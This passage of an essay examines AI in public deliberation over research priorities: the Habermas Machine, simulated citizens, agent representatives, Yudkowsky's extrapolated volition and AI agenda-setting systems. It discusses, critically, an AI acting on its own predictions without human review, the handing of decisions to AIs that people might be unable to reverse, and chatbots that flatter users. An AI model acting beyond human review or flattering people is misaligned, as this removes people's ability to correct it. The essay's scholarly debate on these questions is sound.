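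As a partial remedy, a public agency could buy time on the strongest systems and reserve it for questions with few paying customers, much as Reiss and Kitcher's institute would pay for research on sleeping sickness. Companies want the data and facilities of national laboratories, so governments could ask for a share of computing time in exchange, with a public process for deciding how to use it.

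They could also ask for access to study the harms of AI systems. Even when tobacco companies were hiding what they knew, independent scientists could buy cigarettes and study people who smoked. Outsiders can't study an unreleased AI model unless its owner lets them, so the company can decide what research anyone does on its product.

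## Approximating informed deliberation with AI mediators and simulated citizens

A public agency with access to strong AI systems could use them to consult citizens as well as to do research. In principle, AI could take over several stages of Kitcher's ideal deliberation. A chatbot can tutor people before they choose. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can collect their views, draft a proposal they might all accept and predict how each would vote on it. It can also answer on behalf of people who aren't there. *Agora* (2026) cites a list by McKinney of eleven uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping set the agenda to writing consensus statements.

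Simulating citizens carries a different risk from AI mediation, because the people simulated are absent and can't correct a bad simulation the way participants in a discussion can reject a mediator's bad draft.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator drafts and revises statements meant to win a group's agreement. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

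Participants, usually in groups of five, had five minutes to write down privately their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to select the best ones. The participants then ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, which the participants also ranked. The experiments stopped after one round of criticism, which took about 15 minutes per question, but the cycle could continue.

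The designers also had to decide how to combine people's preferences. An earlier version of the system added up predicted approval scores, which required comparing the strength of different people's wishes, as averaging did in the example of the threatened crop. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores may also reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems.

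To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each act as mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

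Group members' views also moved closer together. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Views did not converge when people only read one another's opinions. However, they converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The Habermas Machine falls well short of Kitcher's deliberation in two ways. First, it doesn't tutor participants. A 2023 trial with 200 people representative of the British population left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the system as a tool for participants who are already informed. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that a cure was close, the machine could write a statement they would all endorse. Second, the participants never talk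 to one another. They learn roughly where the others stand from the group statement, but this is limited mutual engagement.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. This objection isn't decisive for Kitcher, whose deliberators do seek consensus. But a system that searches for agreement may find it by avoiding the hard choice. For example, a whole group could endorse the statement that research should serve everyone's health, but this wouldn't help a funder decide how to divide the money. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that large groups might get short, bland statements.

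### Minority views in large groups

In the small groups, the Habermas Machine gave minority opinions at least proportional weight on average. People on the less popular side made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement. That rose to 36 percent in the revised statement, so the round of criticism evidently helped them.

Larger groups are harder to represent. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), several models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one of them about tariffs. Every model did worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that such summaries also depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions. Magnus worried that the order of the talks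 could change what ideal deliberators want, but the order of the opinions can change these summaries even if nobody's wishes change.

Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further steps. An advantage is that people could check the statement at every level. But if 50 of the 1,000 have a rare disease and sit at different tables, each is outnumbered nine to one, and the tables' statements could leave out their concern.

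Even an accurate account of a minority's view can fail to persuade. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system paraphrased the junior member's private messages to hide who had written them. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored.

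Generative social choice is a more promising way to protect minorities, because it produces several statements that can conflict with one another. It uses a language model to predict how much a given participant would like a statement, and to write the statement that the most members of a group would approve. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) reduced the opinions of 100 participants to five statements in this way. In a sequel of the same name, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total length of the statements and give each group a share in proportion to its size. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% hold the opposite, a 100-word summary has 90 words for the first view and 10 for the second. Boehmer et al. also prove that this guarantee of proportionality weakens only gradually as the model's predictions get worse.

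The same mathematics applies to participatory budgeting, in which a city's residents divide public money among projects. A research funder could therefore use it to stop a majority from controlling the whole budget. But it would divide the money in proportion to how many people want something, so patients who make up 0.1% of the population would control 0.1% of the budget, however severe their disease. Kitcher wanted the other deliberators to give such patients more after listening to them.

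### Simulated citizens

A simulated citizen is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or group would. The simplest kind gets only a demographic description, such as a woman of 45 in Ohio who votes Republican. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more information helps. By November 2026 they had heavily revised the 2024 version, with a newer model and more tests.

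An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for money. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which matters because people don't always give the same answers twice. A language model received each person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, excluding the answers it had to predict.

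| Method of predicting answers to the General Social Survey | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks earlier or later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. By this measure, the best simulation in the table scores 92 percent, while always choosing the most common answer scores 75 percent. The simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that crude method and the person's own consistency, which is a substantial achievement.

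The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of how people behaved in the economic games. The simulations also varied less than the real people and had more ideologically consistent opinions. Across five experiments, they overstated the effect of the treatment by a median factor of 4.9. This is a serious problem for simulating tutoring, because a briefing is also a treatment, and the simulation has to get its effect right.

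Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results with earlier models. They built simulations from people's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The simulations' answers correlated with the people's at about 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for simulations that used only demographics. The two kinds of simulation were practically equal in accuracy. Peng and colleagues chose new and varied tasks, whereas Park and colleagues got their best results on standard survey questions about politics, religion and family. Dividing money between research on a crop disease and cosmology is probably more like the unfamiliar tasks, because few people have an opinion about it for an interview to reveal.

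### Agents that deliberate for people

A mediator still leaves the reading and writing to the participants, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a system of this kind in November 2026 (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). An AI agent asks a person three questions about a policy, then argues on her behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI system drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion.

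The researchers first had AI agents play invented people and discuss open-ended policies on swarms of AI agents. The simulated citizens agreed so readily that every discussion ended as early as the rules allowed. The researchers then asked them to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. Anyone consulting the public about research should probably also ask people to make such trade-offs.

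The measure of an agent's influence was how closely the group's final budget matched what the agent's person wanted. The similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets. If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. An equal split can therefore score well even if the group ignored the person's agent. Comparing the group's budget with those of groups in which the person had no agent is more informative. In 6,000 discussions that used only Google's models, having an agent in the group raised the similarity from 68.8 to 75.0.

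Much of an agent's influence had little to do with the merits of its case. Agents gained influence by writing more, cooperating less, stating their demands in numbers and speaking later. In the same run, each extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points. An agent told to write 100 words instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent at all. This is closer to bargaining than to mutual engagement, and people who knew this could exploit it.

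The researchers also recruited 746 Americans, who tried three procedures. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the agents' discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but the researchers didn't test whether an agent could predict what its person would want after hearing the arguments. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 points when they took part directly, so an agent that faithfully defends someone's first answers may defend a position that person would have given up.

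### Predicting a real panel's decision

Researchers can check a simulation against what people say now, but they have no data on what anyone would say after ideal tutoring, so Larroulet Philippi's objection applies here too. A model could match every survey answer and still mispredict how a person's views would change with tutoring.

Researchers could test the simulations by using them to predict the final judgments of a real mini-public. Before the first session, they would interview the members at length and build a simulation of each. They would give the simulations the same briefings as the members, record their predicted final budgets, and keep the predictions sealed until the real members had finished. The predictions would have to be more accurate than the guess that nobody changes their mind. Researchers could repeat the test with two, four and eight days of tutoring to see whether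 the predictions stayed accurate as the conditions improved. Success would not prove that the model was right about perfect conditions, but it would be much better evidence than a match with today's opinions. It would also not settle whether a correct prediction should have any authority.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran a version of this test on a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They used each of six models to build simulated citizens from the survey records of 498 real respondents. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

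| Share choosing to resume construction | Real panel | Simulated panels (range across six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

The simulations failed at every stage. The real panel ended with a majority for resuming construction, while all six simulated panels had a majority for stopping. Assuming no change in the panel would have given an error of 2.2 points, whereas the closest model was wrong by about 10. Information raised support for resuming by 2.3 points in the real panel but lowered it in five of the six simulated panels, in one case by 28 points. This fits the exaggerated treatment effects in Park and colleagues' experiments, except that here the direction was usually wrong too.

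The discussions seem to have had little effect. When Jang and colleagues stopped the simulated citizens from seeing one another's messages, the panels ended within 9 points of where they had ended with discussion. The transcripts in the team's related experiments looked respectful and responsive, so a convincing transcript is poor evidence that the participants influenced one another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups can also agree too much.

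The test made prediction harder than necessary by giving each simulation only its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The summaries were also a poor substitute for a three-day session with experts and moderators. Simulations built from two-hour interviews might do better. But all six models could correctly state the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, an advantage they would not have in a true forecast.

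Recording people's reasons as well as their choices might also help. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of preferences can't show why someone holds them, and that plain text leaves too much to the model's interpretation. They propose "thick models of value", which give values an explicit structure and should distinguish a change that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. If a system knew only that the mother had voted against paying someone to breed flies, it would keep opposing the research. Knowing that she cared about a treatment for her son, it could infer that she would probably support the research once she understood the connection. This would help most where tutoring corrects a mistake about how to achieve what someone wants. It is less clear how the system would predict what she would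 give up after listening to another family. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

### The tutor's influence and the developer's

Using AI to tutor real people avoids the problem of simulating them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked 4,088 Americans to talk to a chatbot from one of six companies, most of them about one of 12 policy topics and the rest about travel. They compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with those seen in four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. Conversations about policy tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while conversations about travel didn't.

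This is encouraging, since the conversations lasted only about ten minutes. Unlike the polls, though, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. A private tutor can correct a person's ignorance without making her face someone with different needs, which would provide Kitcher's tutoring but not his mutual engagement.

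About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. A tutor with that much influence could do harm. The effects were modest compared with those in earlier research that instructed models to persuade, so whoever writes the instructions could turn a tutor into an advocate. Matching an earlier poll is also an imperfect safeguard, because experts chose what went into that poll's briefings.

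The model's developer seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six companies' chatbots changed people's views. In the Korean test, initial support for the reactors ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the model, although the simulated respondents were the same. In Anthis and colleagues' experiments, agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other companies' models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. A funder that relied on one company's simulated citizens could get a different research agenda if it switched to another company's.

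Using several models would reveal some of these differences but not a bias that all the models share. All six models in the Korean test got the reactor decision wrong. A company may also have a stake in the answer, for instance if its chatbot briefs citizens on how much to spend studying the harms of AI. Hewitt and colleagues consider a departure from the polls especially worrying if it benefits the model's maker.

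### Use on research priorities

None of these experiments had people divide a research budget. The closest is Anthis and colleagues' study, where one topic was AI in biology. Participants divided money among finding new treatments with AI, giving scientists more freedom to use it, restricting its use, and holding developers responsible for misuse. Only the first is mainly a research goal, so this can't show whether agents could help people choose between malaria research and cancer research.

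An AI mediator among real citizens would be the easiest of these tools to try. Citizens in the Dutch climate dialogue produced themes without funding amounts. A mediator could have drafted several complete budgets for the citizens to criticize and rank after human experts had briefed them. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments for people to consider, though they had no way to measure how well the arguments reflected real perspectives. Organizers could at least check whether the simulations raised an objection that nobody in the room had thought of.

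Simulated citizens seem most useful for representing the people Kitcher's critics worry about, who have no vote on a rich country's research, but the better simulations depend on long interviews. Someone who can reach malaria patients in Mozambique for a two-hour interview can also ask them what research they want, and can go back to them when the options change. People not yet born can't be interviewed or take part in a test, so a simulation of their wishes would rest entirely on its builders' assumptions about them and those built into the model.

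## Comparison with extrapolated volition as a target for AI

Simulated citizens would at most advise a funder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, and then act on it. He traces the idea to Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*, but it has nearly the same parts as Kitcher's ideal deliberation.

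### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky distinguishes people's volition from their decisions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly guessing that the diamond is inside. Someone who knows it is in box B but hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating his volition means predicting what he would choose with such knowledge. Kitcher's tutoring corrects the same kind of mistake in the mother who votes against breeding flies.

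Besides correcting for ignorance, the AI would predict what people would choose if they thought faster and better, and it would allow for what they wish they were like. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he really hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred became the person he hopes to be, the plan would horrify him, so the AI wouldn't count it as part of his volition. The AI would also predict how people would influence one another as they learned, since nobody's wishes develop in isolation.

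Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI cautious. Spread is uncertainty about what the improved person would want. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The AI would act only where people's volitions agreed strongly enough. A strong, consistent wish among 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if strength were multiplied by numbers, the 10 percent would have to care more than six times as much. He also thought preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. If people's distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should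 stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky meant extrapolated volition as a starting point for finding out what kind of AI or constitution humanity would prefer, so the AI's first act might be to replace itself. He guessed that people would want emergency help and a few basic rules, but would not want a machine to manage their lives. If their wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely. Before publishing the essay, he decided that its rules for weighing agreement might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct, so he made those rules optional.

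### Bostrom's alternatives and Yudkowsky's later view

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed extrapolated volition in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of indirect normativity, in which programmers who distrust their own moral judgement give the AI a way of finding out what to value instead of a list of values. He compares it with telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, which wouldn't depend on what anyone wants but might be terrible for human beings. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, for example, the AI might convert everyone into matter better suited to producing it. He therefore also considers a compromise in which the AI follows humanity's extrapolated volition only where this is morally permissible.

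This choice resembles the dispute between Kitcher and Keren over whether ideal agreement makes an answer right or is only evidence that it is right. Bostrom's compromise uses both ideas, but it works only if the AI can find out what morality permits.

Yudkowsky's later article on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, advises giving the first superhuman AI limited tasks instead of this goal. Extrapolated volition would be the goal for a second system, after the immediate danger had passed, and rival groups could agree to it in advance. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept an AI that works it out from the evidence, and neither would want one that averaged their estimates. Similarly, people with different values might accept the same method for working out what to do, though they might reject it after seeing the answer.

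| | Well-ordered science | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes count | In 2001, those of one society, whose members consider outsiders; in 2011, all human points of view, including those of people not yet born | Those of everyone now alive |
| Information added | What research could yield, as far as scientists can tell today | Everything the AI knows, along with better reasoning and self-knowledge |
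| How wishes change | An imagined discussion among mutually engaged people | The AI's prediction of how people would grow, alone and together |
| How conflict ends | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote | The AI weighs strength as well as numbers, and leaves alone what people can't agree on |
| Width of the output | A research agenda, with an amount for each project | Potentially anything, but ideally a few basic rules |
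| Who carries it out | Human institutions, by whatever means work | The AI itself |

### Who counts and how conflicts end

Kitcher's 2011 account of the deliberation gives people not yet born their own representatives. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated wishes of living people determine how the unborn, the dead and animals are treated. The Arbital article argues that if people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated selves will, and the AI will then protect animals. It adds that if the programmers gave animals a vote and this turned out to be a mistake, it might be impossible to undo. The same reasoning would let the programmers extrapolate only themselves, since their extrapolated selves would include everyone else if that were right. The article replies that other people, unlike animals, can object to the project or withdraw their support.

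That answer makes membership depend partly on who can cause trouble. A commenter on the article pointed out that giving each living person equal weight is then an odd choice, because it takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Kitcher includes the unborn because the agenda affects them, which avoids this problem. But somebody then has to guess what they will want, which Yudkowsky's rule doesn't require.

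The proposals also treat minorities differently. Kitcher's deliberators vote if they can't agree, so a small group that cares intensely about a crop disease has to rely on the others' sympathy. Yudkowsky's AI would count how much the group cares, which requires comparing different people's wishes, something Kitcher doubted anyone could do.

Counting the strength of people's wishes can also go badly wrong, as Thomas Cederborg pointed out and Yudkowsky accepted in a 2023 addition to the Arbital article. Suppose people's volitions bargain with one another, and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose also that 1 percent of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would provide heaven. Failing to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99 percent, so they would do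 slightly better to accept an agreement that gave them nothing. Kitcher's deliberators could outvote the 1 percent, and mutual engagement would rule out the wish for a hell in any case.

Kitcher can rule it out because he stipulates that his deliberators care about one another. Yudkowsky refuses to build in such values. He admits that if 80 percent of humanity were selfish at heart, their volitions might permit people to create conscious beings and torture them. He still wouldn't give the AI a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three in ten of the rights wrong. The Arbital article suggests a partial remedy, in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. This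 resembles Kitcher's requirement of mutual engagement, but Yudkowsky would use it only if the more inclusive method failed.

Leaving disagreements alone is sensible for many purposes. In the article's example, nearly everyone may agree that an AI shouldn't turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and ignore the second. But a research funder has to divide its budget even if people can't agree on how to split it between cosmology and cancer research, and keeping last year's shares is also a choice. Extrapolated volition could therefore have much wider power than Kitcher's deliberation but settle less about the research agenda.

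### When the improved self is a stranger

Before either proposal existed, philosophers had criticized this kind of idealization in the theory of well-being that Magnus later compared with Kitcher's deliberation. Connie Rosati argued that a person may have no reason to care what her fully informed self, or ideal adviser, would want for her. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper that the adviser needs empathy to understand how much a tactless person hurts his friends. If the tactless person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may matter no more to him than an imaginary self's love of chocolate matters to someone who hates it.

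This objection is usually more serious for extrapolated volition, because Yudkowsky's AI would change people more. Kitcher's deliberators learn about research and listen to one another, but they remain recognizable. Magnus adds that the deliberators choose a research agenda from within their own lives, whereas an ideal adviser has to compare whole lives, each of which would have made her a different person. But mutual engagement changes what people feel as well as what they know. Someone who cares about nobody else would find his mutually engaged self as strange as Rosati's tactless man finds his adviser.

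Yudkowsky's partial reply is that the AI improves people in directions they would themselves choose. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* similarly defends ideal advisers against Rosati by counting people's ideals among their existing motives. This works for Fred, who wants to be free of hatred, but not for a man who is content to be callous. Kitcher would openly overrule the callous man, whereas Yudkowsky's AI might respect his callousness. Respecting it avoids the charge of replacing him with a stranger but brings back the problem of the selfish majority.

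In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 applied his objections to Yudkowsky's proposal. A person may have to live some lives to judge them, but living one can leave her unable to judge another fairly. She could live them one at a time and forget each before starting the next, but when all the memories came back, she would see each life differently from how it had felt, and the process might drive her mad. She might also conclude that her ordinary self was better off dead, as someone might think of himself after a severe brain injury.

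One proposal is to extrapolate many versions of each person along different paths, and let these versions vote and trade in a parliament. No version then has to live every possible life, and the result doesn't depend on a single order of learning. But no member of the parliament has the experience to compare all the lives, and programmers still have to choose which versions get seats. If most paths led to madness, choosing at random could give mad versions a majority.

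In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questioned whether having lived a life makes someone a better judge of it. He said that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want the AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. This is convincing about heroin, but it means that somebody has to decide which experiences inform people and which corrupt them. Edelman and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that preferences can't settle what counts as full information, so anyone who corrects preferences has to bring in other judgements about what is good for people. Kitcher makes his judgements when he describes the deliberators, where critics can see them. An AI's programmers might make theirs in technical choices that few people understand.

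The order in which people learn things is a problem for both proposals. It makes Kitcher's proposal less precise about basic research. Yudkowsky can treat cases where the order matters as spread and have the AI leave people's options open. But if the programmers missed the problem, the AI might act on wishes that depended on which lesson it happened to simulate first.

### A standard for critics and a target for a machine

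If a philosopher misjudges what ideal deliberators would want and wrongly criticizes a funder, the funder can reply. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would act on its prediction of what humanity would want without anyone reviewing it first. In a 2004 mailing-list message, *Collective Volition*, he wrote that the AI would define itself as an approximation to humanity's volition, and he rejected a reader's description of that volition as data the AI would consult.

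Yudkowsky wanted a check before the AI started. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Programmers could cancel the project but not adjust the result to suit themselves. The check is hard to use well because moral progress can look like a disaster. Ancient Greeks who inspected their own extrapolated volition might have stopped the AI because they saw too few glorious deaths in battle. If they hadn't looked, they might have missed a real fault. A funder who adopts Kitcher's ideal faces an easier version of this problem, because it can change a few grants and see what happens.

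Keren's objection that an imagined agreement has no authority is therefore more serious here. Yudkowsky himself wrote that extrapolated volition would have no moral authority, and that he wouldn't feel obliged to change his opinions to match it. He still defended using it, because he thought humanity needed emergency help and the alternative was for programmers to impose their own values. This may justify preventing a catastrophe that almost everyone would want to avoid, but it is a weak reason for letting a machine make ordinary political choices, which people can make for themselves and later reverse.

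The simulated panels in the Korean test couldn't predict what real people would decide after a short deliberation, and Yudkowsky's AI would have to predict decades of moral growth in billions of people. A superintelligent AI should predict much better than those models, but Larroulet Philippi's point that nobody can check such a prediction would still apply.

Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), question the assumption that rational people would settle on one ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They would rather design AI for lasting disagreement, with different rules for different communities. Yudkowsky's proposal needs less agreement than this criticism suggests, because the AI can act on a few shared wishes and ignore the rest. He also acknowledged in 2004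 that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, and accepted this as long as people liked where they ended up. But if moral disagreements last, extrapolated volition would help an AI in emergencies and give it little guidance on most other decisions.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would give AI more freedom. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, he argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral arguments, once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. He thinks this would be much better than locking in current values. Yudkowsky also worried about locking in current values, but his AI would still have to base its conclusions on what human beings would want. An AI that followed its own moral reflection might reach better conclusions, or it might reach ones that no improved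 version of any person would accept. People who had already handed over the decisions might have no way to reverse them.

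## Whether the ideal could govern AI systems that select research questions

Several research groups have built AI systems that suggest what scientists should study next, though nobody has built one that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition. An agenda-setting system is an AI that proposes, ranks or chooses research questions, instead of only carrying out tasks people give it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, isn't one, because biologists had already decided they wanted to know those shapes.

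King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes systems that can take a computational study from idea to manuscript. He thinks human scientists are still better at finding questions that are important and not merely tractable. Better models might close that gap if importance were a fact like the shape of a protein. If Kitcher is right that importance depends on people's interests, closing the gap also depends on the goals designers give the system.

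### Where the priorities come from

In March 2026, the philosopher Khosrowi reviewed the main designs for AI systems that select research questions in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*. Some systems predict what scientists will do. A 2023 project compared ten systems that used a network of concepts from AI research to predict which pairs of unconnected concepts scientists would later study together. A later system predicted which new pairs would be highly cited.

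SciMuse, by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn, uses a language model to write research ideas. Gu and Krenn asked 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting 4,400 of these ideas were on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5, and 394 scored 5. They then trained two models to predict such ratings when experts' opinions are too expensive to collect, and suggested that national funding agencies might adopt such methods.

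Other systems are designed to give scientists new ideas. Sourati and Evans built one that tracks who has worked with whom as well as what they have published, so it can identify promising ideas that scientists are unlikely to reach on their own. With Google's AI co-scientist, the user describes a problem, and a group of AI agents proposes, criticizes and ranks hypotheses. It did impressively in a test at Imperial College London, although the researchers supplied the question. Its top-ranked hypothesis about how genes move between bacteria matched one they had confirmed but not yet published.

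| Target | What counts as a good question | Value it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Future links | Scientists will probably study it | Whatever makes research likely, including money, contacts and fashion |
| Citations | Other scientists will cite the work | The attention of people who publish |
| Expert interest | Research leaders would rate it highly | The curiosity of successful scientists |
| Unlikely ideas | It looks promising but scientists would probably miss it | Departure from current practice |
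| A user's request | It fits the problem the user described | The goals of whoever is using the system |

None of these targets directly measures how many people need an answer. A disease of the rural poor has few researchers, little money and few citations, so a system could correctly predict that scientists will mostly ignore it. If a funder treated that prediction as advice, the neglect would continue. Khosrowi calls this inference from what is likely to what is good a naturalistic fallacy. He also says that an idea isn't worth pursuing just because scientists would otherwise miss it.

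SciMuse comes closest to the part of Kitcher's ideal that gives some weight to scientists' curiosity. But everyone who rated its ideas led a research group, and they rated how interesting the ideas were, not whom they would help.

### When a forecast changes the research

Developers usually test these systems by training them on papers published up to some year and checking whether they predict the papers that followed. Those later papers can't have been influenced by the predictions. But once scientists and funders see a system's predictions, they may act on them, and then the system steers research as well as predicting it.

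Suppose a system predicts that scientists will take up 100 topics, and without the predictions they would have taken up 40 of them. A funder sees the list and favours applications on those topics, so scientists take up 80. The system's accuracy has doubled because the funder acted on its forecasts, not because it became better at forecasting. Some scientists might instead avoid the listed topics because they expect too much competition.

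Khosrowi allows that a system could steer research usefully by speeding up good work, prompting good work that nobody would otherwise have done, or discouraging work that isn't worthwhile. It could also lead scientists into worthless projects or away from good ones. A system's accuracy doesn't show which of these effects it has had, because nobody sees what scientists would have done without it. A funder could measure how far the system had changed the agenda by showing the recommendations to a random half of its review panels and comparing what the two halves funded. To know whether the change was an improvement, the funder would need a separate standard for which research is worth doing, and Khosrowi points out that developers haven't provided one.

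The standard in well-ordered science is the research agenda that ideal deliberators would choose, but nobody knows the whole of that agenda. A developer therefore can't train a system on examples of the deliberators' decisions the way Gu and Krenn trained theirs on ratings from research leaders.

### Letting people set the values

A simple solution would be for people to decide what they want from research and for the AI system to find the best way to get it. This resembles Kitcher's division of labour between citizens and experts. Khosrowi calls this solution the "conditioning view" and raises four difficulties with it.

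People often discover what they value while the research is under way. Machine learning researchers began studying different criteria of fairness partly because their earlier work had produced biased systems. Nobody could have listed those criteria as goals at the start. Kitcher would say that the deliberators can revise their plan, as families do. This works if they revise it often enough, but an AI system that completed ten years' worth of projects between two reviews would leave them few chances.

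A system may also bring in values that nobody chose. Suppose citizens decide that success against malaria is worth twice as much as success against a certain cancer. The system estimates a 0.1 chance of success for a malaria project and 0.3 for a cancer project, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.3. But "success" in its training data means a highly cited paper. If it meant a treatment that reached patients, the chance might be 0.05 for each project, and the malaria project would score higher, at 0.1 to 0.05. The citizens' weights are the same in both cases, so changing them wouldn't correct the mistake. This seems the most serious of the four difficulties, because people could believe they were in control when they weren't.

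Third, institutions may not be able to enforce the arrangement. A scientist who stops to consider whether a recommendation serves the public may lose a grant to one who follows it without question.

Khosrowi says existing systems don't represent values explicitly or let people ask for recommendations that depend on them. He makes a partial exception for the AI co-scientist, which accepts detailed instructions, but warns that its agents' internal debate could bring in other values unnoticed. The limits of existing systems are probably temporary, since anyone can write a list of goals for a language model. But the system may still interpret the list in ways its users can't see.

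Khosrowi considers the objection that automation adds nothing new because human funders also have hidden values. He answers that automation spreads the same fault much further. One reviewer who undervalues prevention affects a few grants, but a system with that bias could affect every grant a country makes.

### Human direction and the election comparison

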